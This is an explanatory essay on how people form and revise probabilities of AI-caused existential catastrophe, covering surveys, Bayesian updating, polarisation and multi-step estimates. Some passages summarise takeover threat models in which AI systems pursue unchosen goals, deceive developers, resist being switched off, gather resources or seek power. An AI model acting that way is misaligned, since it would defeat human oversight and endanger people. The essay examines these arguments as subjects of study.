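# Staying at even odds on AI danger: how people form and revise probabilities on a question they cannot test

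## The question, and what an answer of 50% can mean

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. AI developers have argued about the danger for decades, mostly among themselves. The argument reached the wider public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, two leading AI companies, resigned and accused both of gambling with people's lives. His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (the problem of making AI systems act as people intend), supported him and put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above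 10%. This was a personal estimate, as Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* noted, and Hubinger added that the risk from today's models remains low.

People in the field call a person's probability of an AI catastrophe a p(doom), and published figures run from almost 0 to almost 100%. A p(doom) is a credence, which is a probability that expresses how strongly a person believes a claim. Some people who have heard the cases for and against danger settle on a credence of about 50%, or even odds, and stay there. How definite an answer that is depends on which claim they had in mind and what they meant by the number.

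### The claim has several versions

"Doom" has no agreed meaning. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) noted that some people use it to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Researchers who want comparable answers have to choose a wording, and they have chosen different ones.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in October 2023 and gave participants one of three versions of a question about AI catastrophe. The first asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. The second added "within the next 100 years". The third asked about the same outcome, but only if caused by human inability to control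 advanced AI. Median answers were 5% or 10%, depending on the version. The third version can't describe a more probable event than the first, since a catastrophe from uncontrollable AI is also a catastrophe from AI. Yet 51% of the people asked about control answered 10% or more, against 47% of those asked the first question. The gap is small and different people answered the two questions, but the result suggests that wording affects the answers in ways unrelated to the content of the claim.

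The same survey asked everyone to assume that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers will exist at some point, and then to judge how good or bad the result would be. Someone who sees a 50% chance that such machines will ever exist, and a 50% chance of catastrophe if they do, would put the probability of catastrophe at 50% under that assumption but 25% without it (leaving aside dangers from weaker systems).

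Other researchers count deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and forecasters, defines a global catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In the 2026 survey behind its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe of that size by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and at 10% if it is rapid. The median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Neither kind of event is the same as an existential catastrophe. Humanity could recover from the death of a tenth of its members, and it could permanently lose control of its future without anyone dying. Estimates also depend on the deadline. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reported that even some sceptics see a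 real chance of catastrophe within the next 1,000 years.

The 50% that lists of p(doom) figures give for Paul Christiano does not distinguish between the outcomes he estimated. Christiano once led alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026. His 2023 estimates, which appear in *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*, were 22% for an AI takeover, 20% for most humans dying within ten years of building powerful AI, and 46% for humanity having "irreversibly messed up" its future in that time. The 46% includes the 22% for takeover, another 9% for most people dying in some other way, such as a more destructive war, and about 15% for futures that go wrong without either. Quoting him as saying that AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone more than doubles his estimate for most humans dying.

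### The case for danger and the case against

The case for serious danger begins with capability. Companies are trying to build systems that outdo people at science, strategy, persuasion and computer security. A system that outdoes people at practically everything is usually called a superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, asked on BBC radio how many examples anyone knows of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, and according to ZME Science he could offer only a baby and its mother. If people could not overrule such a system, its goals would decide what happened, and developers do not write those goals themselves. They adjust a network until it behaves well in training, and many different goals can lead to the same good behaviour. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this a central point of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone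 Dies*. As International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* summarizes it, engineers grow these networks rather than design them, and cannot inspect what the networks plan. A system could be dangerous without hating anyone, because its goals could compete with people's needs. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that most goals could make use of resources that people now use. Competition makes it hard to wait until researchers understand the problem better, because a company that slows down risks falling behind a rival that does not. People may also give up control without any struggle, by delegating one decision after another, a worry that David Krueger of the non-profit Evitable expressed in L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

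Sceptics reply that this story ignores how long change may take and how people would respond. Suppose that AI systems roughly as good as humans at programming, research and computer security exist for several years before anything far better. A commenter on *The Problem*, an online statement of the danger case, argued that superhuman systems would then arrive in a world very different from today's, because it would already contain the human-level ones. Slow change also gives people a chance to correct mistakes. Stevinson (2024), in *Is AI an Existential Risk?*, draws a comparison with aviation, where a passenger in 1930 was about 200 times as likely to die as one forty years later, and expects engineers to learn to test and understand neural networks too. Sceptics also object that the argument has many steps. A story with ten independent steps, each 90% likely, has only a 35% chance of being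 true as a whole. Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, distrusts long chains of reasoning built on imperfect concepts, and suspects that a selection effect shapes which arguments people discover and pass on. An earlier fear gives this caution some support. *On AI Doom* recalls that Manhattan Project scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere, but mostly stopped worrying after they did the calculation.

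Neither case refutes the other. Sempere objects to estimates such as 80% by 2070 but still considers the risk important. Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can also count against the sceptic, since humanity's survival may require many things to go right. A participant in the discussion of *I believe some AI doomers are overconfident* remarked that whoever chooses the baseline, and decides which side bears the burden of proof, is "the sovereign". The two camps' estimates can also be closer than their tone suggests. The sceptical *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak* describes a personal estimate of 2–20% as very low, while Hubinger's "more than 10%" alarmed millions, though it covered a much shorter period.

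### Why nobody can check the answer

For ordinary questions there is a routine way to judge probabilities. A forecaster looks for a base rate, meaning how often events of a similar kind have happened in the past, and often uses it as a prior, the credence a person holds before taking a given piece of evidence or argument into account. When the outcome is known, the forecaster can calculate a Brier score:

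(p − outcome)²

Here p is the stated probability, and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who forecasts a 70% chance of rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. The rule rewards honesty, because a person who believes the chance is q but announces p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so it can never do very badly or very well. Over many forecasts, one can also check calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match frequencies. About 70% of the events given a 70% chance should happen. A well-calibrated forecaster can still be poor at discrimination, the separate skill of telling what will happen from what won't.

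For an AI catastrophe, the routine fails at its first step, because the base rate depends on which events count as similar. No technology has wiped out humanity, which suggests a rate near zero. Hinton instead looks at cases where one party is more intelligent than the other. He says the less intelligent one almost never stays in control, which suggests a high rate.

The event would also happen only once. If humanity reaches 2100 safely, a person who said 5% scores 0.0025 and a person who said 50% scores 0.25. The person who said 5% looks much wiser, but even if the danger really had been 50%, humanity would have had an even chance of reaching 2100 safely. The score also arrives too late to help anyone who has to form a view now. For extinction, survival is the only result that could ever be recorded, because extinction would leave nobody to record it.

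Publishing an estimate can also change the outcome. A high estimate may frighten governments into preventing a catastrophe, and then look mistaken because the catastrophe didn't happen. A high estimate can also make a catastrophe more likely. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* separates people who think the world mostly cannot prevent a catastrophe from people who think it can but won't. If the public hears "won't" as "can't", it may give up on prevention. One way to limit the problem is to specify in the question how people will respond to the danger. When Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a Harvard talk about Soares's book, they told respondents to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". A person who expects governments to step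 in could reasonably give a high answer to that question and a low one to a question without the clause.

The lack of a test shows how little evidence supports any particular number. Stevinson goes too far in treating it as a reason to put the danger closer to fiction than to fact, because the prediction that people will keep control of AI throughout the century is just as impossible to check today. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) writes that experts fall back on their best guesses because there is so little empirical evidence, and recommends other ways of handling the uncertainty. Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that "nobody knows how to estimate it", and in the same answer called 10% a not unreasonable estimate.

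### Five things a person at 50% may mean

An answer of 50% can mean that a person has weighed the arguments and found the evidence about equal on both sides. The number is then a judgement, and a new argument or observation of any strength ought to shift it.

People also often say 50% when they mean "I have no idea." They aren't claiming to have weighed anything, and might pick 50% for any yes-or-no question about an unfamiliar subject. Experts can use numbers this loosely too. Axios observed that inside an AI laboratory, even a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

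A person can also arrive at 50% by splitting the difference between two camps that are far enough apart. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put the probability of doom at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist and sceptic, considers doom a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The midpoint is close to 50%, but it depends on trusting other people's judgement, and choosing different people would change it. In 2024, for example, Hinton said that he personally thought the risk was above 50%, but that he gave 10–20% once he took other people's opinions into account.

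A person may instead be torn between two pictures of the world. In one, AI is a technology that people control and repair like any other, and the chance of catastrophe is, say, 5%. In the other, people are building something that will outmanoeuvre them, and the chance is 95%. Equal belief in the two pictures gives 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 95% = 50%, although neither picture contains a 50% risk. Such a credence has little resilience, meaning that new evidence would move it a lot. One discovery about which picture is true would send it most of the way to 5% or 95%. Something like this seems to be common among AI researchers. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 64% gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad long-run outcomes, and many who put a high probability on bad outcomes also put a high probability on good ones.

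Finally, some people said 50% once, perhaps for a good reason, and then stopped following the arguments. Their answer looks like a firm conviction to others, but it has stayed the same because they no longer read anything that could change it.

These five people would look the same in a survey that records only the number. Before the talk, the Harvard audience's median answer was "40–60% (roughly a coin flip)", which any of the five could have chosen. Kestin and Soares also asked how confident people were, on a scale from "pure guess" to "firm, unchangeable view", and only 17% called themselves very or completely confident. Those answers help to separate guesses from judgements, but they do not show whether a judgement came from weighing evidence or from averaging other people's opinions.

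Many people who find both sides sensible never give a number. One contributor to an online discussion of AI risk wrote that the arguments for and against worrying both made sense to him, and that the two sides would still disagree even if they agreed on every fact that can be established today. He thought they differ mainly over how to act when the best available model of the future is probably wrong. If that model predicts danger, worried people would hold back until better models predict otherwise. Their opponents think a model that is probably wrong is not reason enough to hold back, and would carry on and see what happens. He was describing a dispute about the burden of proof, which does not imply any particular probability, including 50%.

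## Theory: what good arguments on both sides should do to a probability

A person who finds the worried and the sceptical cases equally good may conclude that the probability of catastrophe is 50%. That does not follow. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a credence in the light of evidence, shows why. It is simplest when stated in odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, 75% is 3 to 1, and 10% is 1 to 9. The rule is:

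new odds = likelihood ratio × old odds

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a piece of evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Evidence with a ratio of 3 triples the odds of the claim, evidence with a ratio of 1/3 cuts them to a third, and evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

Suppose the best argument for danger has a likelihood ratio of 3 and the best reply has a ratio of 1/3. Someone who starts at 50% rises to 75% after hearing the argument and falls back to 50% after hearing the reply. Someone who starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, rises to odds of 3 to 9, or 25%, and then returns to 10%. Both people judged the debate a draw, and both were right to end where they began. Balanced arguments are a reason to keep one's prior, whatever it was. Someone who cites the balance as a reason for even odds has assumed a prior of 50% without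 saying so, and needs some other reason for that prior.

An argument reports nothing new about the world, and a perfect reasoner would have thought of it already, but it can be evidence for real people because they may not have known that such a good argument existed. The likelihood ratio then compares how probable it is that someone could make a case this strong if AI will cause a catastrophe with how probable it is if AI won't. Nobody has measured that ratio for AI danger, so the 3 above is only an illustration. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets that people tend to overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence.

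### Arguments that share a premise

Three arguments with a ratio of 3 each have a combined ratio of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, which takes a person from 50% to 96%. The multiplication is correct only if the arguments are independent. Roughly, this means that if we already knew whether the danger was real, hearing one argument would not help us predict whether the others were any good.

Arguments about AI often don't meet this condition. Someone may argue that AI systems will deceive their developers, resist being switched off, and gather resources, but base all three arguments on the premise that training gives AI systems goals nobody chose. Suppose that premise has a probability of 90% if the danger is real and 30% if it is not. An argument that fully convinces a listener of the premise has a ratio of 90/30, or 3. If the other two arguments bear on the danger only through the same premise, they add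 nothing, and the listener should stop at 75%. Real arguments usually also add some evidence beyond the shared premise, so the correct combined ratio probably lies between 3 and 27.

Sceptics can make the same mistake. They may argue that developers will correct their errors and that governments will step in, but both arguments depend on there being some warning before the trouble becomes irreversible.

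Counting arguments instead of premises can reverse a conclusion. Suppose a person at 50% hears three arguments for danger, each with a ratio of 3, and two independent arguments against, each with a ratio of 1/3. If the three arguments for danger rest on the same premise, their combined ratio is still 3, so the correct total is 3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/3, which puts the person at 25%. If the person treats those three arguments as independent, they get 27 × 1/9 = 3 and end at 75%. A reader's impression that the two sides are evenly matched is therefore unreliable until they have checked how many separate reasons each side has.

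### What today's credence implies about later ones

Bayes' rule also requires a person's credence today to equal the average of the credences they might hold later, weighted by the probability of coming to hold each one. If that average were higher than today's credence, the person would already have a reason to raise their credence.

*Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) illustrates this with GPT-6, which was then hypothetical. Suppose a person thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", and would put the probability of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their credence in doom today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. They can reasonably expect to become more worried, because the 80% chance of an 8-point rise is balanced by a 20% chance of a 32-point fall.

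The averaging rule limits how far a person can expect to move. As Carlsmith points out, nobody should think there is more than a 1/x chance that their credence will grow x-fold. Someone at 5% can give at most a 10% chance to ever being at 50%. The limit also applies to falls, so Yampolskiy, at 99.99%, can give at most a 1% chance to ever dropping to 99%. People at even odds have far more room and can consistently give a chance of up to 5/9, or about 56%, to reaching 90% one day. A person can therefore say 50% now and still expect to be nearly sure later, as long as the possible changes in each direction balance.

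Carlsmith came to think that he had broken the rule himself. In a 2021 report he put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the probability that sufficiently advanced AI systems would exist by then at 65%. Those numbers imply that the probability of catastrophe would be only about 8% if such systems arrived. But when he imagined facing machines that outdid people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would justify. Soon afterwards he more than doubled his 5% estimate.

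A bet shows what is wrong with the earlier numbers. Suppose a person expects to put doom at 20% if GPT-6 turns out to be frightening. They agree that, in that case, they will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 if doom occurs, assuming the buyer could collect. GPT-6 does turn out to be frightening, but they now put doom at 50%, so they have to sell for $30 a ticket they value at $50.

The averaging rule assumes that a person's later credence will be a rational response to more information, so people should not always adopt the fears they expect to have. Someone afraid of flying may know that they will think a crash is likely once they are on the plane, but they should not raise their estimate while still on the ground. Carlsmith trusts his future self on AI because that self will have seen more, but he calls this a judgement call.

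Some people can reasonably expect to grow more worried even though they think catastrophe is unlikely. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace, one of the researchers behind the large survey of AI experts. A passenger on a river boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, the passenger will see a sign saying so after one mile. A waterfall would have a 10% chance of being big enough to kill the passenger, so the chance of death is now 8%. If no sign appears, it rises to 10%. The passenger is 80% sure of becoming more worried, but only by two percentage points. A sceptic who expects powerful AI to arrive, and expects people to survive it, is in a similar position. If the sceptic's estimate of catastrophe jumps to 50% when the AI arrives as expected, something else must have changed, or the earlier estimate was too low.

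### How much a credence should move

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned the averaging rule into a test of whether people revise their beliefs sensibly. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a person's credence. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the credence, so it is 0.25 at 50% and falls to zero at 0% or 100%. If a person follows Bayes' rule, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

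A hypothetical test for dangerous AI comes out positive 60% of the time if the danger is real and 40% of the time if it is not. A positive result, with a likelihood ratio of 60/40, moves a person from a prior of 50% to 60%, and a negative result moves them to 40%. Either way, the squared movement is 0.1² = 0.01, and uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. For the person torn between a 5% and a 95% picture of the world, finding out which is true would produce a squared movement of 0.45² = 0.2025 and again reduce uncertainty by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.0475.

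People who keep changing their minds without becoming surer fail this test. Augenblick and Rabin prove that if someone starts at 50% and follows Bayes' rule, the squares of their changes in probability have at most a 5% chance of adding up to more than 2.69. Someone who swings from 40% to 60% one day and back the next adds 0.04 a day and passes that limit within ten weeks. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay calculated that the chance of going from 20% to 30% and back ten times should be no more than about half a percent.

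Swings like these seem to happen. Carlsmith writes that on some days he can't see how AI could turn out well, and on others the story of machines plotting a takeover strikes him as suspiciously specific. He mentions a possible explanation, again from Grace, that people can hold only part of the evidence in mind at once. If so, the daily swings come from what a person happens to be thinking about, and the average of their answers over several weeks may describe their belief better than any single day's answer.

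A person who stays at 50% for years passes the test, because their movement and their fall in uncertainty are both zero. Augenblick and Rabin explain that nobody can use one person's record to show that they moved too little, because evidence can arrive in a form that rarely justifies more than tiny changes. Their measure also misses errors in a move that starts at exactly 50%. Someone who always jumps from 50% to 75%, whatever they hear, breaks the averaging rule, but their squared movement and fall in uncertainty are both 0.0625. Finding out whether a person at even odds is ignoring evidence therefore requires examining the evidence itself.

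In a study of more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, forecasters more often revised their probabilities too much than too little. On average, their probabilities moved 20% more than their gains in certainty justified. But those questions had known outcomes and a steady supply of news, so the result may not carry over to AI catastrophe.

### Arguments that somebody selected

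A person who goes to a talk by a worried expert knows beforehand that the expert will argue that AI is dangerous. The averaging rule implies that a rational listener cannot expect the talk to raise their credence on average, however persuasive such talks usually are. Suppose a skilled speaker would give an impressive talk 95% of the time if the danger were real and 90% of the time if it were not. An impressive talk then has a likelihood ratio of 95/90 and should raise a listener's credence from 50% to a little over 51%. A poor talk has a ratio of 5/10 and should lower it from 50% to 33%, so the listener learns more from a poor talk than from an impressive one.

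The same reasoning applies to a whole literature. Sempere argues that a small, intelligent community has spent years producing arguments that AI is dangerous, and that no community has put the same effort into arguments against. He quotes members of his forecasting group, Samotsvety, who compare the situation to Christian apologetics. Christianity has more full-time defenders than full-time critics, so a newcomer who weighs the available arguments will often find the defenders ahead. People whose first reaction to AI risk is that the chance is below one in a million rarely spend their careers arguing against it, so many of the objections they might have developed never get written.

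Sempere also describes how people worried about AI answer critics one at a time. Each newcomer has a different objection, and someone in the community can answer it. The newcomer loses the argument, but nobody has weighed all the objections together. Sempere finds it suspicious that moving to the San Francisco Bay Area so often makes people more worried. Separating people from their usual surroundings makes them more likely to adopt a group's beliefs, whether those beliefs are true or false. A recent arrival's conversion therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 in Bayes' rule, which makes it weak evidence for the beliefs.

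None of this shows that the worried side is wrong. Sempere's colleagues concede that defenders of evolution also had many prepared answers to creationists, and that early supporters of a correct but unpopular theory would look much the same. Selection makes the arguments weaker evidence, which should move people back towards their priors. Longer sceptical essays, such as Stevinson's, have also appeared since Sempere wrote in early 2023. Sceptical arguments are subject to selection too, because AI companies have a commercial interest in some of the reassuring ones.

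Another reason for caution is that the listener may be unable to judge the arguments. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019, first published in 2013), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander recalls a friend's complaint that people lack the basic skill of accepting the conclusion of a valid argument, however unpopular or inconvenient. Alexander decided that accepting every such conclusion would be a terrible idea. He gives the example of a reader who is not a historian, who may find a fringe theory of history convincing, then find the rebuttal just as convincing, and be no better able to tell which is right. For a reader like that, being convinced is weak evidence, since they would probably have been convinced whether or not the theory was true. The sensible course is to stay with the prior, or with what specialists think.

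Some disagreement about AI comes from this attitude. A comment on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* suggests that many machine-learning researchers doubt whether abstract argument can establish a strong conclusion without more direct data. They might find no flaw in the case for danger and still see no reason to act on it.

The obvious objection is that a person who distrusts every argument they cannot refute can no longer learn from arguments. If the danger is real, no one's reasoning will convince them of it, and anything else they wait for may come too late. Sempere ends by worrying that he may have put himself in a position where other people's arguments can no longer change his mind.

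One reply is that the distrust should depend on how well a person can check the argument. A programmer can test a claim about software and should change their mind if it holds up, even if they would be right to ignore an equally polished theory about ancient Egypt that they can't check. A distrustful person can also name other evidence that would change their mind, such as a successful prediction or a change of view among specialists.

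But anyone who gives that reply must still keep their probabilities consistent. Carlsmith imagines a sceptic who stays below one in a thousand until the case for doom appears in a leading scientific journal. If the sceptic sees a 10% chance of that happening, and would then go above 1%, their credence today should already be above one in a thousand (0.1 × 1%). The distrust must also work in both directions. Carlsmith recalls a worried person saying in 2018 that he would accept empirical arguments for concern, but only theoretical arguments for comfort. That breaks the averaging rule, because if an observation would make a person more worried, failing to make it must leave them at least slightly less worried.

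Learned distrust is therefore a legitimate reason to keep the same probability after hearing a good case on each side. But like arguments that cancel out, it supports staying at 10% or 90% just as well as staying at 50%.

### Why shared evidence need not bring people together

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that, under certain conditions, priors stop mattering once enough evidence comes in. Suppose two people start with different probabilities, watch the same endless stream of observations, and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule. If neither gives a probability of zero to anything the other considers possible, each can be certain that their forecasts about the whole remaining future will become arbitrarily close. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, sums up the condition on their opinions as "not too opinionated".

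QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, illustrates the process with a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. (Strictly, a related theorem covers a coin with a single fixed bias.) A sceptic starts out expecting heads on 11% of flips, and an optimist on 89%. They come to agree about the next flip much sooner than about the distant future. After 600 flips, they give the next one about a 64% and a 65% chance of heads, but their probabilities for some statement about the endless run of future flips still differ by 23 points.

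Most of the theorem's conditions do not hold for AI catastrophe. Worried people and sceptics see different evidence, since they read different authors and trust different sources. The evidence is also finite, and the theorem does not guarantee agreement by any particular date. Two people might eventually make identical forecasts for next year's AI systems and still disagree completely about 2070.

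Two people can violate the condition about ruling things out even if they agree on which observations are possible. Suppose one is certain that a coin lands heads half the time, and the other is certain that it does so 60% of the time. Both accept that any particular sequence of a thousand flips could happen, but neither will ever learn from the flips, because each gives zero probability to the long-run frequency that the other expects. For the same reason, evidence can't change the view of someone who is completely sure that AI is an ordinary technology, or that nobody could control a superintelligence, but it can change the view of someone who gives both possibilities some weight.

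Rational people can even move further apart after seeing the same evidence. *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2021) shows that this can happen when the shared evidence is finite, and sometimes when it is endless. If two people agree on the likelihood ratio, they must move in the same direction, because the ratio is above 1 for both of them or below 1 for both. To move in opposite directions, they have to disagree about something that affects how they read the evidence.

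*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) gives a numerical example inspired by a well-known 1979 experiment, in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two conflicting studies and each group became more convinced of its own view. In the example, Alice thinks there is an 80% chance that the death penalty deters crime, and an 80% chance that most experts believe it doesn't. Bob thinks there is a 20% chance that it deters crime, and an 80% chance that most experts believe it does. So both suspect that the experts are wrong. They also agree that a study finds the truth 90% of the time if the experts are right, but only 50% of the time if the experts are wrong, because of the experts' bias.

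Now one study finds that the death penalty deters crime, and another finds that it doesn't. If the experts are right, the probability of this pair of results is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If they are wrong, it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Alice and Bob therefore both treat the conflict as evidence that the experts are wrong. Alice believes that if the experts are wrong, the death penalty probably works, so her likelihood ratio for deterrence is about 1.8 and she rises from 80% to 88%. Bob believes that if they are wrong, it probably doesn't work, so he falls from 20% to 12%.

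With the same numbers, two people who both start at 50% on deterrence can read the same pair of studies with mixed results, reason correctly, and end up 28 points apart. Someone who shared Alice's opinion of the experts would rise to 64%, and someone who shared Bob's would fall to 36%. A person who had no idea what the experts thought would stay at 50%.

A single event can also divide people. In a 1991 experiment, supporters and opponents of nuclear power read about a real breakdown that operators had safely contained, and each side became more confident in its own view. Jern and colleagues suggest that supporters may have expected breakdowns and taken the containment as a sign of safety, while opponents may have taken any breakdown as a sign of danger. When an AI system is caught misbehaving in a test, people can interpret the result in the same two ways.

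These examples show that polarisation can be rational, though Jern and colleagues say they do not know whether the people in the experiments reasoned this way. When they generated probabilities at random for the kinds of situation that allow polarisation, people moved apart in only 5% to 12% of cases. Polarisation is easier to explain when people disagree about sources. Suen (2025), in *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation*, finds that rational people who disagree about how biased their information is can remain divided even when plenty of public information is available. Many arguments about AI reach the public from people who either fear the technology or sell it, so people can easily disagree about how biased those arguments are.

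None of this explains predictable polarisation. Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, points out that we can often predict how our own opinions will shift. The averaging rule forbids this if the shift has an expected direction. Someone who is sure that a year in the Bay Area would leave them more worried about AI, and whose worry would then be rational by the usual standards, should be more worried before they go. Dorst argues that these standards are too strict when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that it isn't obvious what a rational person should make of it, and that predictable drift can then be reasonable. Arguments about AI danger seem to fit that description well. But if he is right, a person who expects to drift can no longer treat that expectation itself as a sign that something has gone wrong.

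## Theory: whether ignorance justifies 50%

Balanced arguments leave people at the prior they started with, so anyone who defends even odds needs a reason for starting there. The usual reason is ignorance. If nobody knows whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe, it can seem fair to give catastrophe and survival equal probabilities. This applies the principle of indifference, under which a person who knows of n possibilities and has no reason to favour any of them should give each a probability of 1/n.

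### The answer depends on the list

The principle of indifference gives sensible answers for a die, whose six faces are alike in every way that matters. For AI, its answer depends on how people divide up the future, even if the evidence stays the same. If the possibilities are catastrophe and no catastrophe, each gets 1/2. If they are extinction, permanent disempowerment and a good outcome, each gets 1/3, and the probability of catastrophe rises to 2/3 because the first two are both catastrophes. If catastrophe stays a single possibility and the good outcome is split into a future of abundance, a future much like the present and a future in which people give up AI, the probability of catastrophe falls to 1/4.

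In one online exchange, a commenter argued that survival deserves no special status once AI transforms the world, so the chance of survival is 50/50. Another replied that, by the same reasoning, no particular number of survivors deserves special status. If every number from zero up to the population of an intergalactic civilisation is equally likely, extinction has almost no chance. The second commenter did not believe this conclusion, but could not see how the argument for it differed in structure from the argument for 50/50.

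A better list doesn't help when the unknown is a quantity. Suppose a person knows only that AI will take between one and four years to go from human level to far beyond it, and that society can adapt only if this takes at least two. If every duration is equally likely, the chance that society fails to adapt is 1/3. But the person could just as well treat every speed as equally likely, from a quarter of the distance per year to the whole distance, and then the chance is 2/3.

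The same problem arises when the question has a deadline. Someone who pleads ignorance and gives a 50% chance of catastrophe by 2050 and a 50% chance by 2100 implies that there is no chance of a first catastrophe between those dates.

A defender of 50% can divide the possibilities simply into true and false. Alexander (2023), in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, recommends 50% for the nonsense question "are bloxors greeblic?" and adds that anyone who gives another number must make a specific case for it. That seems right for a sentence nobody understands. Even then, "bloxors are greeblic" and "bloxors are greeblic and heavy" can't both get 50% unless every greeblic bloxor is sure to be heavy. And people who have heard the arguments about AI know far more than nothing. Alexander himself, after thinking about the question at length, said 33%. Equal shares make sense when the evidence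 supports each possibility equally, as it does for the faces of a die. Ignorance alone can't establish that, or even determine which possibilities to list, and experiments have found that the options on a list can shift people's answers.

### Even odds on every step

Some people apply 50% to each step of an argument instead of its conclusion. If a catastrophe requires six independent premises to be true, and each has a probability of 50%, the catastrophe has a probability of (1/2)⁶ = 1/64, or 1.6%. If any one of six independent failures would cause a catastrophe, and each has a probability of 50%, the catastrophe has a probability of 1 − 1/64, or 98.4%. A person who assigns 50% to every question can therefore end up almost certain that a catastrophe will or won't happen, depending on how someone else structured the argument.

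The best-known multi-step estimate for AI is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which gave the 5% figure that he later more than doubled. Its six premises concern the period up to 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. Nate Soares gave his own probabilities for the same premises in his 2021 review, *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Other reviewers did the same, and one was much more sceptical.

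| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | A sceptical reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans, understands power and outdoes the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 85% | 30% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Systems that won't seek unintended power are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 90% | 15% |
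| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 50% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% | 30% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 75% |
| Product | 5% | 69% | 0.4% |

Soares objects to Carlsmith's method as well as his numbers. He argues that if people try to look "reasonably uncertain" about each of n steps, their answer will tend towards 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject. That is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the number of steps. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy.

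Carlsmith had seen the danger and recalculated with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. He also restated the argument in terms of things going well, which gave a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares replies that the restatement doesn't check the estimate, because it still assumes that humanity survives if any one premise fails. He would rather list what survival requires, and gives as an illustration at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Someone who gives these 50%, 75% and 60% gets a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith answers that survival probably doesn't require all three, since people might get through with less time or less competent researchers. But he concedes that catastrophe doesn't require all of his own premises either. He therefore calls his estimate a lower bound, though he doubts that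 the routes to catastrophe it leaves out contain most of the risk.

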